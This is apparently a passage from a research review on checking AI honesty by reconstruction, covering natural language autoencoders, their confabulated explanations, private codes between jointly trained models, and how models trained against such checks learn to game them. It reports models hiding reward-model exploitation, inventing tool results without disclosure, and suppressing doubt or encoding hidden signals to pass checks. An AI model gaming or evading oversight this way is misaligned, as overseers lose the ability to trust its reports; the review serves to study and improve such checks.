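Ren and colleagues' MASK measures false statements, but question reconstruction can still help with another kind of deception, the withholding of true information. Suppose the assistant instructed to bring in afternoon customers replies, "The Mill Street pharmacy opens at nine on Saturdays." It has said nothing false, but the question inferred from this reply will probably leave out the closing time.

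This doesn't reveal whether the assistant is hiding the closing time or doesn't know it. The overseer can ask for the closing time directly, first in the same conversation and then in a new one without the sales instructions. If the assistant says "six" in the first and consistently says "one" in the second, the contradiction is evidence of a lie. Reconstruction only identified the missing information to ask about.

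## Does recovering a model's internal state from an explanation show that the explanation is faithful?

Recovering a model's internal state from an explanation shows that the explanation contains information about that state, but not that its claims are true. The best evidence comes from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026). An NLA consists of two models, a verbaliser that turns an internal state into a few short paragraphs of English and a reconstructor that turns the English back into the internal state.

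Here the internal state replaces the question, and the explanation replaces the answer. Some entrants in the eliciting latent knowledge contest proposed a similar reward, but the organisers could only reason about how a reporter might cheat. Researchers can now train such a system and read what it writes.

An explanation is faithful to a model if it correctly describes what the model's internal state represents and how that state affects the output. Nobody can check this directly, so most experiments check whether the explanation's claims are true of the text the model was reading, which is easier.

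### From numbers to words and back

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, every word or part of a word has an activation, which is a long list of numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recorded activations at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. The verbaliser is a copy of the model that receives an activation in place of a word, along with an instruction to describe it. The reconstructor is a shortened copy that receives only the description and outputs a list of numbers.

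Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means that it recovers every activation exactly.

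This formula does not require the verbaliser to write readable English. In some early experiments, its output became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a model would probably use to predict the next word. The verbaliser learns to write these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the descriptions. This step alone brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

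The verbaliser then trains with reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward the more accurately the current reconstructor recovers the activation from its description. The reconstructor trains on the new descriptions at the same time. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes an explanation as "good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". The technical paper gives a more careful account, stating that the training does not explicitly reward explanations for being faithful.

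### What the explanations revealed

In one case study, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

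In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

Early versions of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations described the user as a Russian speaker long before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language.

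In all these cases, a separate method confirmed what the NLA had suggested, but the case studies don't show how often further investigation failed to confirm a plausible explanation.

In an auditing experiment, an AI auditor had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviour of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 without seeing its training data. Anthropic had trained the model to exploit supposed errors in reward models, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one.

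Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the explanations reveal things that a model cannot report itself. For example, they asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's author, giving it either the essay or only an NLA's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations while it read the essay. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the essay.

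They also gave Qwen tasks it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without disclosing it. Some NLA explanations of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". A judge found such signs of invention in only about 1 percent of explanations of passages without inventions. A reconstructor given only the final answer would have no comparable evidence.

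NLAs are attractive for detecting dishonesty mainly because they don't rely on the model's own answer. A model might lie if asked whether it thinks it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser may give an honest report even then, because its reward depends on describing the activation fully. On a well-known programming benchmark, the explanations indicated that Claude suspected a test on 26 percent of problems, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. These rates also changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or pushed the internal state towards or away from suspicion.

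### Most specific claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured accuracy by having another model split the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 into separate claims and compare them with the source text. Claims about the text's theme were true 64 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for claims about named people, places or things and 24 percent for claims about other details, such as quotations.

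The false claims were usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real Korean source that the passage did not name. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading the explanations for recurring themes and treating them as hypotheses.

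They also tested whether the reconstructor could separate true claims from false ones. Deleting a claim made the reconstruction worse, and on average deleting a true claim hurt it more than deleting a false one. But they call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of individual claims, and the results for single explanations were noisy.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in their explanations had no support in the source text or contradicted it. In an example from a similar NLA, the text said that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Gellell and Ellzell resemble the real surname, so these wrong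 names may still have helped the reconstructor.

A reader could still learn a lot about the text from an explanation in which most of the statements were wrong. A judge given only the explanation picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97 to 99 percent of the time.

### Starting from false descriptions

An NLA can also learn to reconstruct activations from descriptions that are almost entirely false. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers had Claude write related but untrue statements about each text, then used them in the warm start of an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. After the warm start, this NLA explained 33 percent of the variance, compared with 61 percent for one that had started from ordinary descriptions. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 68 and 70 percent.

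Yet 99.3 percent of the claims from the NLA with the false start did not fit the text. The ordinary NLA was also unreliable, with the share of its claims that fit the text falling from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent at the end of training. Its claims were still about eleven times as likely to fit the text as those from the NLA with the false start, but the two reconstruction scores hardly reflected this difference.

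The reconstructions may have been fairly good because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, and the activation at that position depends heavily on the last word. The false statements may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn. The experiment used one small model and a small set of documents, so the figures for larger models could differ.

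### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, asked which claims the reconstruction actually depends on. The method is to replace one claim with a false alternative, leave the rest of the explanation unchanged, and reconstruct the activation again:

grounding of a claim = score with the original claim − score with the changed claim

The reconstruction score runs from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Dingeto counts a claim as grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a small threshold. A grounded claim can still be false, because this test measures only whether the reconstruction depends on the claim.

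The test covered 1,517 specific claims in explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1 percent of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2 percent at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6 percent at 0.10.

These figures are lower bounds, because the reconstruction score reacts weakly even to content that is present. In a related control, it recovered only 28 percent of the time a topic known to be in the activation. If the main test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share of grounded claims at the middle threshold would be about 7.5 percent, which is still low.

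Edits that change more than the claim can cause the opposite error. One of the two models that Dingeto tried as editors often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made about seven times as many claims appear grounded. The published figures use a different editor, which changed only the intended claim 99.3 percent of the time.

Other changes to the explanations indicate what the reconstructor was using.

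| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the words that carry content | 0.04 |

The score held up under rewording but dropped when the content was lost, so Dingeto concludes that it depends mainly on the general subject of the text. Many specific facts may not have been in the activation. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read activations, recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject.

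*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a 2026 forum post, seems to contradict this. With one of Anthropic's released NLAs, replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.394, while changing the topics and style lowered it by only 0.103. In the author's own NLA, these specific details also mattered more than the topics, although about 90 percent of the details were false.

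Both results could be right, because Dingeto changed one claim at a time. Suppose an explanation names three kings of Korea, none of whom appears in the text. If we replace one with a king of France, the other two still point to Korea, but replacing all three removes the clue. The reconstructor can therefore depend on a group of false names without depending much on any one of them.

### Private codes

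A verbaliser and reconstructor trained together can also give words meanings that only they share. Dingeto looked for such private codes by training small models on stories made from a template, so the truth was always known. Each story mentions a name, a place and an object before the point where the NLA reads the activation. An activity and a final discovery come afterwards, so the activation cannot contain them.

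In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. According to the NLA's explanation, she is at a market with a mirror, and later paints and finds a shell. The explanation still had a near-perfect reconstruction score of 0.94. The table shows how much the score fell when Dingeto changed each word.

| Word in the explanation | Truth | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
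| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the only true one. It depended most on "paint", although the activation had no information about what Mia would do later. The reconstructor must have learned to use the word as a signal for something else.

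Such codes developed in all five runs of standard training. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen this verbaliser's output. The reconstruction depended on the coded wording in 53 to 89 percent of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8 to 23 percent with the independent one. True claims that had affected the original reconstruction still affected the new one, so the independent reconstructor was not simply worse. The result was similar when the independent reconstructor had learned from differently phrased sentences.

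The false city names in the earlier example worked the same way. Image models trained to convert a picture into another form and back have also hidden signals in the pictures they produce.

Full-sized NLAs show less sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, reordered their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. These changes would have broken a code that relied on exact wording. But a false name usually survives translation, so the tests could miss a code in which one name stands for another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough training pressure would probably produce hidden codes eventually.

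Dingeto tried rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims, but the verbaliser learned to rearrange its sentences, which raised the reward without grounding more claims. A more successful remedy was to change how the model under study is trained. Small added classifiers have to read selected facts from its activations during training, which encourages the model to keep those facts easy to read. New NLAs for the small story models then reported the selected facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared.

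The remedy worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, where it raised the share of true words in the explanations from 6 to 44 percent. Dingeto also replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, which removed about 87 percent of the usual penalty for a false word. An independent probe still ranked true words above false ones with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 in a model without the remedy. But the remedy protects only the facts that somebody selected in advance, and most of its benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the extra classifiers.

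### Does better reconstruction bring more false claims?

Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and evaluated the explanations as training progressed. Reconstruction improved, and the explanations became more useful for answering questions about the text, but they also contained more unsupported claims and more unclear or repetitive writing. The correlation between reconstruction quality (FVE) and an index of these faults was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma.

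These correlations need careful interpretation, partly because only half of the index measures unsupported claims and the rest measures writing defects. Any two quantities that rise during training will also be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. In the Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Neither group found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

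Lek and colleagues identify one weakness in the reward. The reconstructor has to commit to a single guess, and the verbaliser's reward depends on how close that guess is. If all activations have length 1, the smallest possible average squared error for an explanation is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that the explanation could describe, and ‖μ‖ is the length of that average.

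If an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the average of the four directions is zero and the error is 2. The explanation "left or right" rules out half of the possibilities, but the average of those two directions is also zero. The error is still 2, so the verbaliser gets no credit for a correct and useful explanation.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the explanation "left or right" is enough to identify the activation as right. The reward adds up the results over many noise levels and approximates how probable the actual activation is given the explanation. The table compares the two methods. Accuracy is how often a judge correctly identified properties of the text, such as its topic or language,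 from the explanation alone.

| Model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, standard NLA | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims with almost no loss of accuracy, but most of its claims still lacked support, and its reward doesn't check them against the text. The example of the four directions shows why the new reward can favour more informative explanations, but not why those explanations should contain fewer falsehoods. Lek and colleagues leave that question to future research.

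### Identifying a state without explaining it

Even an explanation that fits the text perfectly could be wrong about the model. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a reconstructor only needs the explanation to identify the state, even if it doesn't describe what the state does.

An explanation might say that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, we could delete the second claim without lowering the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

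For comparison, researchers in an earlier experiment asked Claude to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the feature had not played the role the researchers attributed to it, the replacement would probably not have changed the answer in this way.

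Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar experiment with an NLA. In their prompt, even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and used the difference to alter the model's activation, after which the model gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the explanation captured what the model believed about its situation.

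Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but point out that it might have represented the instructions rather than a belief. The evidence for that influence also came from changing the model's activation and watching its behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. They make a similar objection about suspicion of being tested. Some internal state clearly distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but it could represent the artificial style of the prompts.

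Šekrst and Geld add that the standard advice to confirm an explanation by other means is hardest to follow for the claims that matter most. Researchers could check the account of the Russian answers against training data, but they may have nothing comparable for checking a claim that a model is secretly pursuing a goal. Šekrst and Geld recommend testing a sample of such claims by altering the model's internal state, and publishing the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the rate for uncheckable ones. They also want explanations to separate the part that identifies a state from the part that describes what the state does.

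Their argument shows that a good reconstruction is not enough to show that an explanation is faithful, but nobody has directly measured how often NLAs are wrong about what a state does.

Bazzani and Mossing come closest to testing this. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and selected those it got wrong. They then removed the hint to see whether it had caused each error. A judge had to determine from the NLA's explanation alone whether the hint was the cause. Performance improved early in training, but not with further training or any of their changes to the method. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

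### Adding a reward for true claims

Two experiments added a direct reward for accuracy. In one, the forum post's author rewarded the verbaliser for each name or number that also appeared in the source text. The share of names and numbers that matched rose from 12 to 42 percent, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. The false names had helped the reconstructor, but they were evidently unnecessary, since true ones helped it just as much. However, the check looks only for exact matches, so a verbaliser could satisfy it by putting a name from the source into a false sentence.

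When Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to judge the claims throughout training, the explanations contained fewer false claims but became vague. One described a text about a Korean language programme as an "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". When they used the judge only for the last 50 training steps, the claims became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

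The verbaliser also received activations from 28 layers instead of one, and a summary of the activations at earlier positions. The combined changes improved results on most tests. But some abilities declined with longer training while reconstruction continued to improve. After the first 100 of 500 steps, for example, the explanations became less likely to mention how the model had solved a mathematics problem. Stopping training at the best reconstruction score would therefore not produce the most useful explanations for every purpose.

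### What carries over to questions and answers

Changing one claim at a time works just as well on ordinary answers. By this test, the pharmacy's closing time is not grounded. An overseer could change each claim in an answer in turn to find which ones don't affect the reconstruction score. In many factual answers, these will include what the person wanted to know.

Explanations can leak the original text too. Bazzani and Mossing trained one NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive positions. On average, its explanations contained a run of 11 tokens (words or word parts) copied directly from the text, compared with about 3 for the standard version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens, without any explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA, so a verbaliser could achieve much of a good score by simply copying the text.

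The private codes in Dingeto's experiments depended on joint training. A fixed reconstructor cannot learn that "market" means "forest". Most of the question checks described so far use a fixed reconstructor, so this result does not apply to them directly. Swapping in a second reconstructor is still an easy precaution when the two models have trained together. If the second reconstructor can recover the questions from true answers but not from some other answers, the wording of those other answers is worth checking for a private code.

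Other findings depend on the target being a list of numbers. Squared distance gives partial credit for a near miss, so naming the wrong Korean king can improve the score if his name produces an activation close to the right one. Comparing questions by their embedding vectors has the same weakness, as with "New York City" and "Los Angeles". The probability p(q|a) does not reward such resemblance. It also gives credit to an answer that narrows down the possible questions without identifying a single one, so it already avoids the weakness that Flow-NLA corrects.

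NLAs have one advantage over question reconstruction, which is that an activation, unlike a question, can contain the facts that the explanation is supposed to report. A true claim can therefore improve the reconstruction, and on average true claims improved it more than false ones.

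## What happens when a model is trained to pass the check?

Training a model on its reconstruction score can improve its answers, but the model may also learn wording that raises the score without improving the answers. Such wording matters more as the training pressure increases.

The example about capital cities shows why. In the formula from Yerram and colleagues, training gives each answer a probability proportional to p(a|q) · p(q|a)^α, where a larger α means stronger pressure. The model starts by answering "Canberra" 79 percent of the time, with a reconstruction score of 0.9875, and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" 1 percent of the time, with a score of 1. At α = 4, training has almost eliminated "I don't know" and the single word "Sydney", but the false sentence is still rare. At α = 347, the false sentence is as common as "Canberra", and at α = 1,000 it makes up more than 99.9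 percent of the answers.

The scores are the same throughout. But once the low-scoring answers have gone, a difference of about 0.01 in score, caused by wording, decides the outcome. If the model also sometimes said "Canberra is the capital of Australia", that sentence would score 1 too. Training would then favour both full sentences over the bare name, but the ratio of true sentences to false ones would not change.

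Selecting answers by score has a similar effect without changing the model. Suppose one answer in a hundred restates the question, and restating it always earns the top score. If a developer samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will restate the question about 15 percent of the time. With 200 samples, this rises to about 87 percent.

### Restating the question

The easiest way for a model to pass is to copy the question into its answer, because this requires no knowledge. Wang and colleagues tested FLIP against inserted paraphrases of the question, but they did not use a model trained to find the most effective wording.

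An and colleagues had to deal with copying when they trained search agents, because an agent's first query is often close to the question. Their method, Cycle-Consistent Search, rebuilds the question from the record of the agent's searches. Suppose the question is "What is the population of the city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born?" A good agent finds that the architect is Adrian Smith, that he was born in Chicago, and that Chicago has about 2.7 million people. If the agent stops after finding Chicago, the record suggests a question about the architect's birthplace. If it looks up the building's structural engineer instead of the architect, the record suggests a question about the engineer.

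The reward comes from five steps:

1. The agent writes search queries, reads the results and gives a final answer.
2. A program deletes the final answer from the record.
3. A small model finds the names in the queries and replaces each one with a label for its type, such as "location". The search results stay as they are.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads what is left and writes the question that the agent most likely received. Its instructions are to use only evidence from the search results, and to write "N/A" if there isn't enough.
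5. The reward is the cosine similarity between the embedding vectors of the two questions.

The agent makes five attempts at each question, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The reconstructor does not change.

The table shows the average share of correct answers on seven question-answering benchmarks. The judge in the third column is a language model that scores the agent's searches and answers against written criteria.

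| Model | Best method without training | Trained on a judge's scores | Trained on correct answers | Cycle-Consistent Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.486 | 0.580 | 0.601 | 0.606 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.461 | 0.579 | 0.649 | 0.636 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.607 | 0.624 | 0.649 | 0.662 |

Rewarding reconstruction worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, even though the reconstruction method doesn't use correct answers in training. The differences between the last two columns are too small to rank the methods. Training on correct answers may also have been at a slight disadvantage, because it rewarded only exact matches, while the benchmarks accepted any wording with the right content.

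The advantage over the judge is less secure for the largest model, where it comes entirely from one benchmark, TriviaQA. On that benchmark, Cycle-Consistent Search scored 0.896 and the agent trained on the judge's scores only 0.556. On the other six, the judge-trained agent averaged slightly higher, at 0.636 against 0.623.

An and colleagues also tested their method on long research questions with no single correct answer, using detailed grading criteria. It scored 14 percent higher than training on correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B and 20 percent higher for Qwen3-4B. Training on short factual answers apparently carried over less well to long reports.

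To find out how much leakage mattered, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with different parts of the record visible to the reconstructor.

| What the reconstructor sees | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Unmasked queries, search results and final answer | 0.561 |
| Unmasked queries and search results | 0.545 |
| Search results only | 0.584 |
| Masked queries and search results | 0.606 |

The unmasked queries did harm, since removing them was better than leaving them in. Masking them was better than removing them, probably because a masked query still shows what the agent wanted from each search. An and colleagues conclude that the final answer is also a harmful shortcut, but the table doesn't support this. With unmasked queries, deleting the final answer lowered accuracy from 0.561 to 0.545. They did not test masked queries together with the final answer.

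Masking also doesn't fully prevent copying, because it removes only names. In one of the paper's examples, the agent's first query is the whole question, "Which pianist born in 1954 composed Wenji?", and masking hides only "Wenji". The search returned a page about a different composer, Liu Wenjin, so the reward was low. But an agent that copies the question can earn a high reward if the search results supply the missing names. The instruction to write "N/A" should prevent some of this, depending on how reliably the reconstructor follows it.

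The success of Cycle-Consistent Search is little evidence that reconstruction can check an answer, because the reward does not depend on the answer. Suppose an agent finds the Mill Street pharmacy's current notice, which gives its Saturday closing time as one o'clock, but tells the customer it closes at six. It earns the same reward as an agent that made the same searches and answered correctly. Training even makes the false answer more likely, because it reinforces everything the agent wrote in a successful attempt. The agents became more accurate because training rewarded good searching, and a model with the right documents usually reports them correctly even without a reward for honesty.

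### Padding with recognisable detail

An answer can reveal its question without repeating it. "Customers of the Mill Street pharmacy often plan their Saturday around its opening and closing times" gives no opening hours, but a reconstructor could easily infer the customer's question from it. Deleting restated questions would not remove this sentence.

The details in an answer also don't have to be true to reveal the question. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, hid multiple-choice questions from language models and showed them only the answer options, most of which are wrong. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8 percent of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna reconstructed 25.9 percent, and the weakest model reconstructed 9.3 percent.

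Some of these successes probably came from memory, since the models may have seen the benchmarks in training. Stronger models were also better at reconstructing the questions, so a better reconstructor may need only a few familiar details to recover a question. This is a concern for any training that uses well-known public questions. Cycle-Consistent Search took its training questions from two such collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, although its reconstructor had instructions not to rely on its own knowledge.

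Image captioning offers the best evidence of what happens when training rewards detail. In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe images and videos so that a second model, which saw only the caption, could answer multiple-choice questions about them. The second model answered questions rather than reconstructing them, but the reward still depended on what a reader could recover from the text. The captions kept getting longer, since a longer caption is more likely to contain the answer to any given question. Without a limit on length, over 30 percent of them became so long that the system cut them off.

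The remedy was a bonus for short captions. Captions of up to 2,048 tokens received the full bonus, which then fell steadily to zero at 3,072 tokens. Caption length stabilized, and the captions remained about as useful to the second model.

The limit controlled the length of the captions but not their accuracy. On a benchmark that checks which objects a caption mentions, training raised recall (the share of reference details that the caption covered) from 29.9 to 54.8 percent but lowered precision (the share of the caption's details that matched the reference) from 80.3 to 70.6 percent. Penghui Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in precision partly to correct details that the references left out, and partly to small errors and occasional hallucinations. Training penalizes a false detail only if one of the questions depends on it.

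*CCCaption* (2026) lists excessive length and severe hallucinations among the problems that reinforcement learning has brought to captioning. It proposes separate rewards for completeness and correctness. A length limit can't replace the correctness reward, since a short caption can also be wrong.

### Preferring specific claims to hedged ones

Suppose a user asks when the Mill Street pharmacy closes on Saturdays, and the assistant is only fairly sure. If it replies, "It closes at one on Saturdays, I think, but the hours may have changed, so check the notice," a reconstructor might infer that the user asked whether the hours have changed. The original question is easier to reconstruct from "The Mill Street pharmacy closes at one on Saturdays," and would be just as easy to reconstruct if the answer said "six" instead. Since the reward doesn't depend on whether the stated time is correct, an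 unsure model earns the most by hiding its doubt.

There seems to be no published experiment that trains a model on question reconstruction and then measures how often it admits uncertainty. The closest evidence again comes from captioning. In *No Detail Left Behind*, Gaur, Singh and Tapaswi (2024) studied a reward called self-retrieval, in which an existing model must pick the right image out of a group using only the caption. Captioning systems often start out writing vague captions, such as "There is a herd of zebras standing around", which fit many images. Training on self-retrieval made the captions more distinctive but less faithful to the images, with more hallucinations.

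The retrieval model was fixed, so it and the captioning system could not have developed a private code together. An invented detail can still help a caption pass the check if it makes the caption match the right image better than the other images.

Gaur and colleagues reduced the problem by starting from better captions, since a model that can already describe fine details is less likely to invent them. They combined several human descriptions of each image with a machine-written one, and followed the human descriptions wherever the two conflicted. This cut hallucinations in the training captions by 41.6 percent. They also began self-retrieval training with small groups of images and gradually made the groups larger. On groups of three similar images, their model's captions identified the right image 67.7 percent of the time, compared with 53.3 percent for an earlier self-retrieval system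 and 33.3 percent for guessing. The captions also became more faithful.

Training with reconstruction can also reduce hallucinations directly. In *CycleCap*, Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues (2026) trained captioning models using a fixed image generator as the reconstructor. The generator draws a picture from the caption, and the reward is the similarity between this picture and the original. A penalty keeps the captioning model's word probabilities close to their starting values. All four models tested improved on every captioning benchmark and on a hallucination test. The largest, Qwen2-VL-7B, went from 3.85 to 4.02 on the hallucination test, where 6 is the best possible score.

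The result depended on how the two pictures were compared. With a measure that responds mainly to visual structure, a smaller model's hallucination score fell from 3.63 to 3.49, and its score on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about the caption fell from 69.7 to 64.1. With a measure closer to human judgments of similarity, both scores rose.

The reward probably works here because the original image contains the facts the caption should report. If the caption mentions a dog that isn't in the photograph, the generator will draw one and its picture will differ from the original. The pharmacy question, by contrast, does not contain the closing time.

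### A signal hidden in a picture

The remaining way of passing requires two models to use the same hidden signal, which they can learn to do if they train together. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) report a clear case in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. CycleGAN converts images from one style to another and back. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps, with one network turning photographs into maps and another turning maps into photographs. Training rewarded the two networks for reproducing the original image after converting it there and back, while further networks penalised images that did not look realistic.

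The reconstructed photographs were suspiciously good. One original showed black dots on a white roof. The map showed the roof as solid grey, yet the second network put the dots back in exactly the right places. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the map, they found that the first network had hidden information about the photograph in faint variations across areas that had looked blank.

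Very small changes to the map destroyed the signal. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, which is practically invisible, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also ruined the reconstruction. Smoother noise had little effect, even though it changed the map's visible content more. The second network evidently relied much more on the hidden signal than on the visible content.

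Both networks contributed to this. The second network became more sensitive to signals of this kind as training continued, so Chu and colleagues needed smaller and smaller changes to a map to make the network produce a photograph of their choice.

The hidden signal arises because a map contains less information than a photograph. Many photographs, with different roofs and trees, correspond to the same map, so a map without a hidden signal can't identify just one of them. The penalty for unrealistic maps did not prevent the signal, because it was too faint to make the maps look wrong. A short answer can also contain too little information to identify its question. A correct "yes" fits countless questions, so if training requires a reconstructor to recover the right one, the model has to put the missing information somewhere.

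### When "punk" means "child"

Language can change in a similar way. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) connected a French-to-English translator to an English-to-German one. The first model's reward was the probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, given the English translation. Both models learned at the same time, and neither was rewarded for good English.

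The table shows the BLEU scores.

| Training | French to English | French to German, through English |
|---|---|---|
| Before training together | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second model learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models learn | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with a reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both learn, with rewards for fluency and for matching an image | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When both models were trained without further constraints, the German score rose by eight points while the English score fell by more than half. Some of the damage was to grammar, as in one English message that ended "looking on the table table table table table table". The messages had at first grown even longer, so Lee and colleagues limited each to the length of the French sentence. This prevented endless repetition but did not stop the English from changing.

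The two models had also given some words new meanings. In one run, the first model wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", which the second correctly translated into the German for "a child is sitting on a rock". The first model used "punk" in 15 of the 35 test sentences that should have contained "child". No training text connected the two words, so the models must have developed this meaning together. Private codes in activation explanations, in which "market" could stand for "forest", arise the same way.

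A reward for fluent English, calculated by a separate language model, restored much of the English score, but words still occasionally changed meaning. Lee and colleagues therefore added a reward for English that matched a photograph of the scene, and found no more examples like "punk". The photograph helps prevent these changes because it provides evidence about the meaning that does not come from either translator.

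Both additional rewards also improved the German, so there were better ways to communicate than the private code that training happened to find when nothing discouraged it.

### True sentences with a private meaning

A code can also consist entirely of true and fluent sentences. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker to describe one of two similar cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick the right one. They compared the accuracy of a listener trained with the speaker to that of human listeners. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

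| Speaker | Listener trained with it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Invents its own language | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Writes ordinary captions, without any reward | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Caption writer trained on the listener's success | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from ordinary language | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Chooses among captions from an unchanged caption writer | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The speaker with the best score was useless to people. Training an ordinary caption writer on the listener's success raised the listener's score but made the captions less useful to people. The drift penalty recovered less than half of the lost usefulness.

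The most successful speaker used an unchanged captioning model to generate 20 captions. Training affected only how the speaker chose among them, using a noisy channel score. This keeps the language normal because training can't change how the captions are written.

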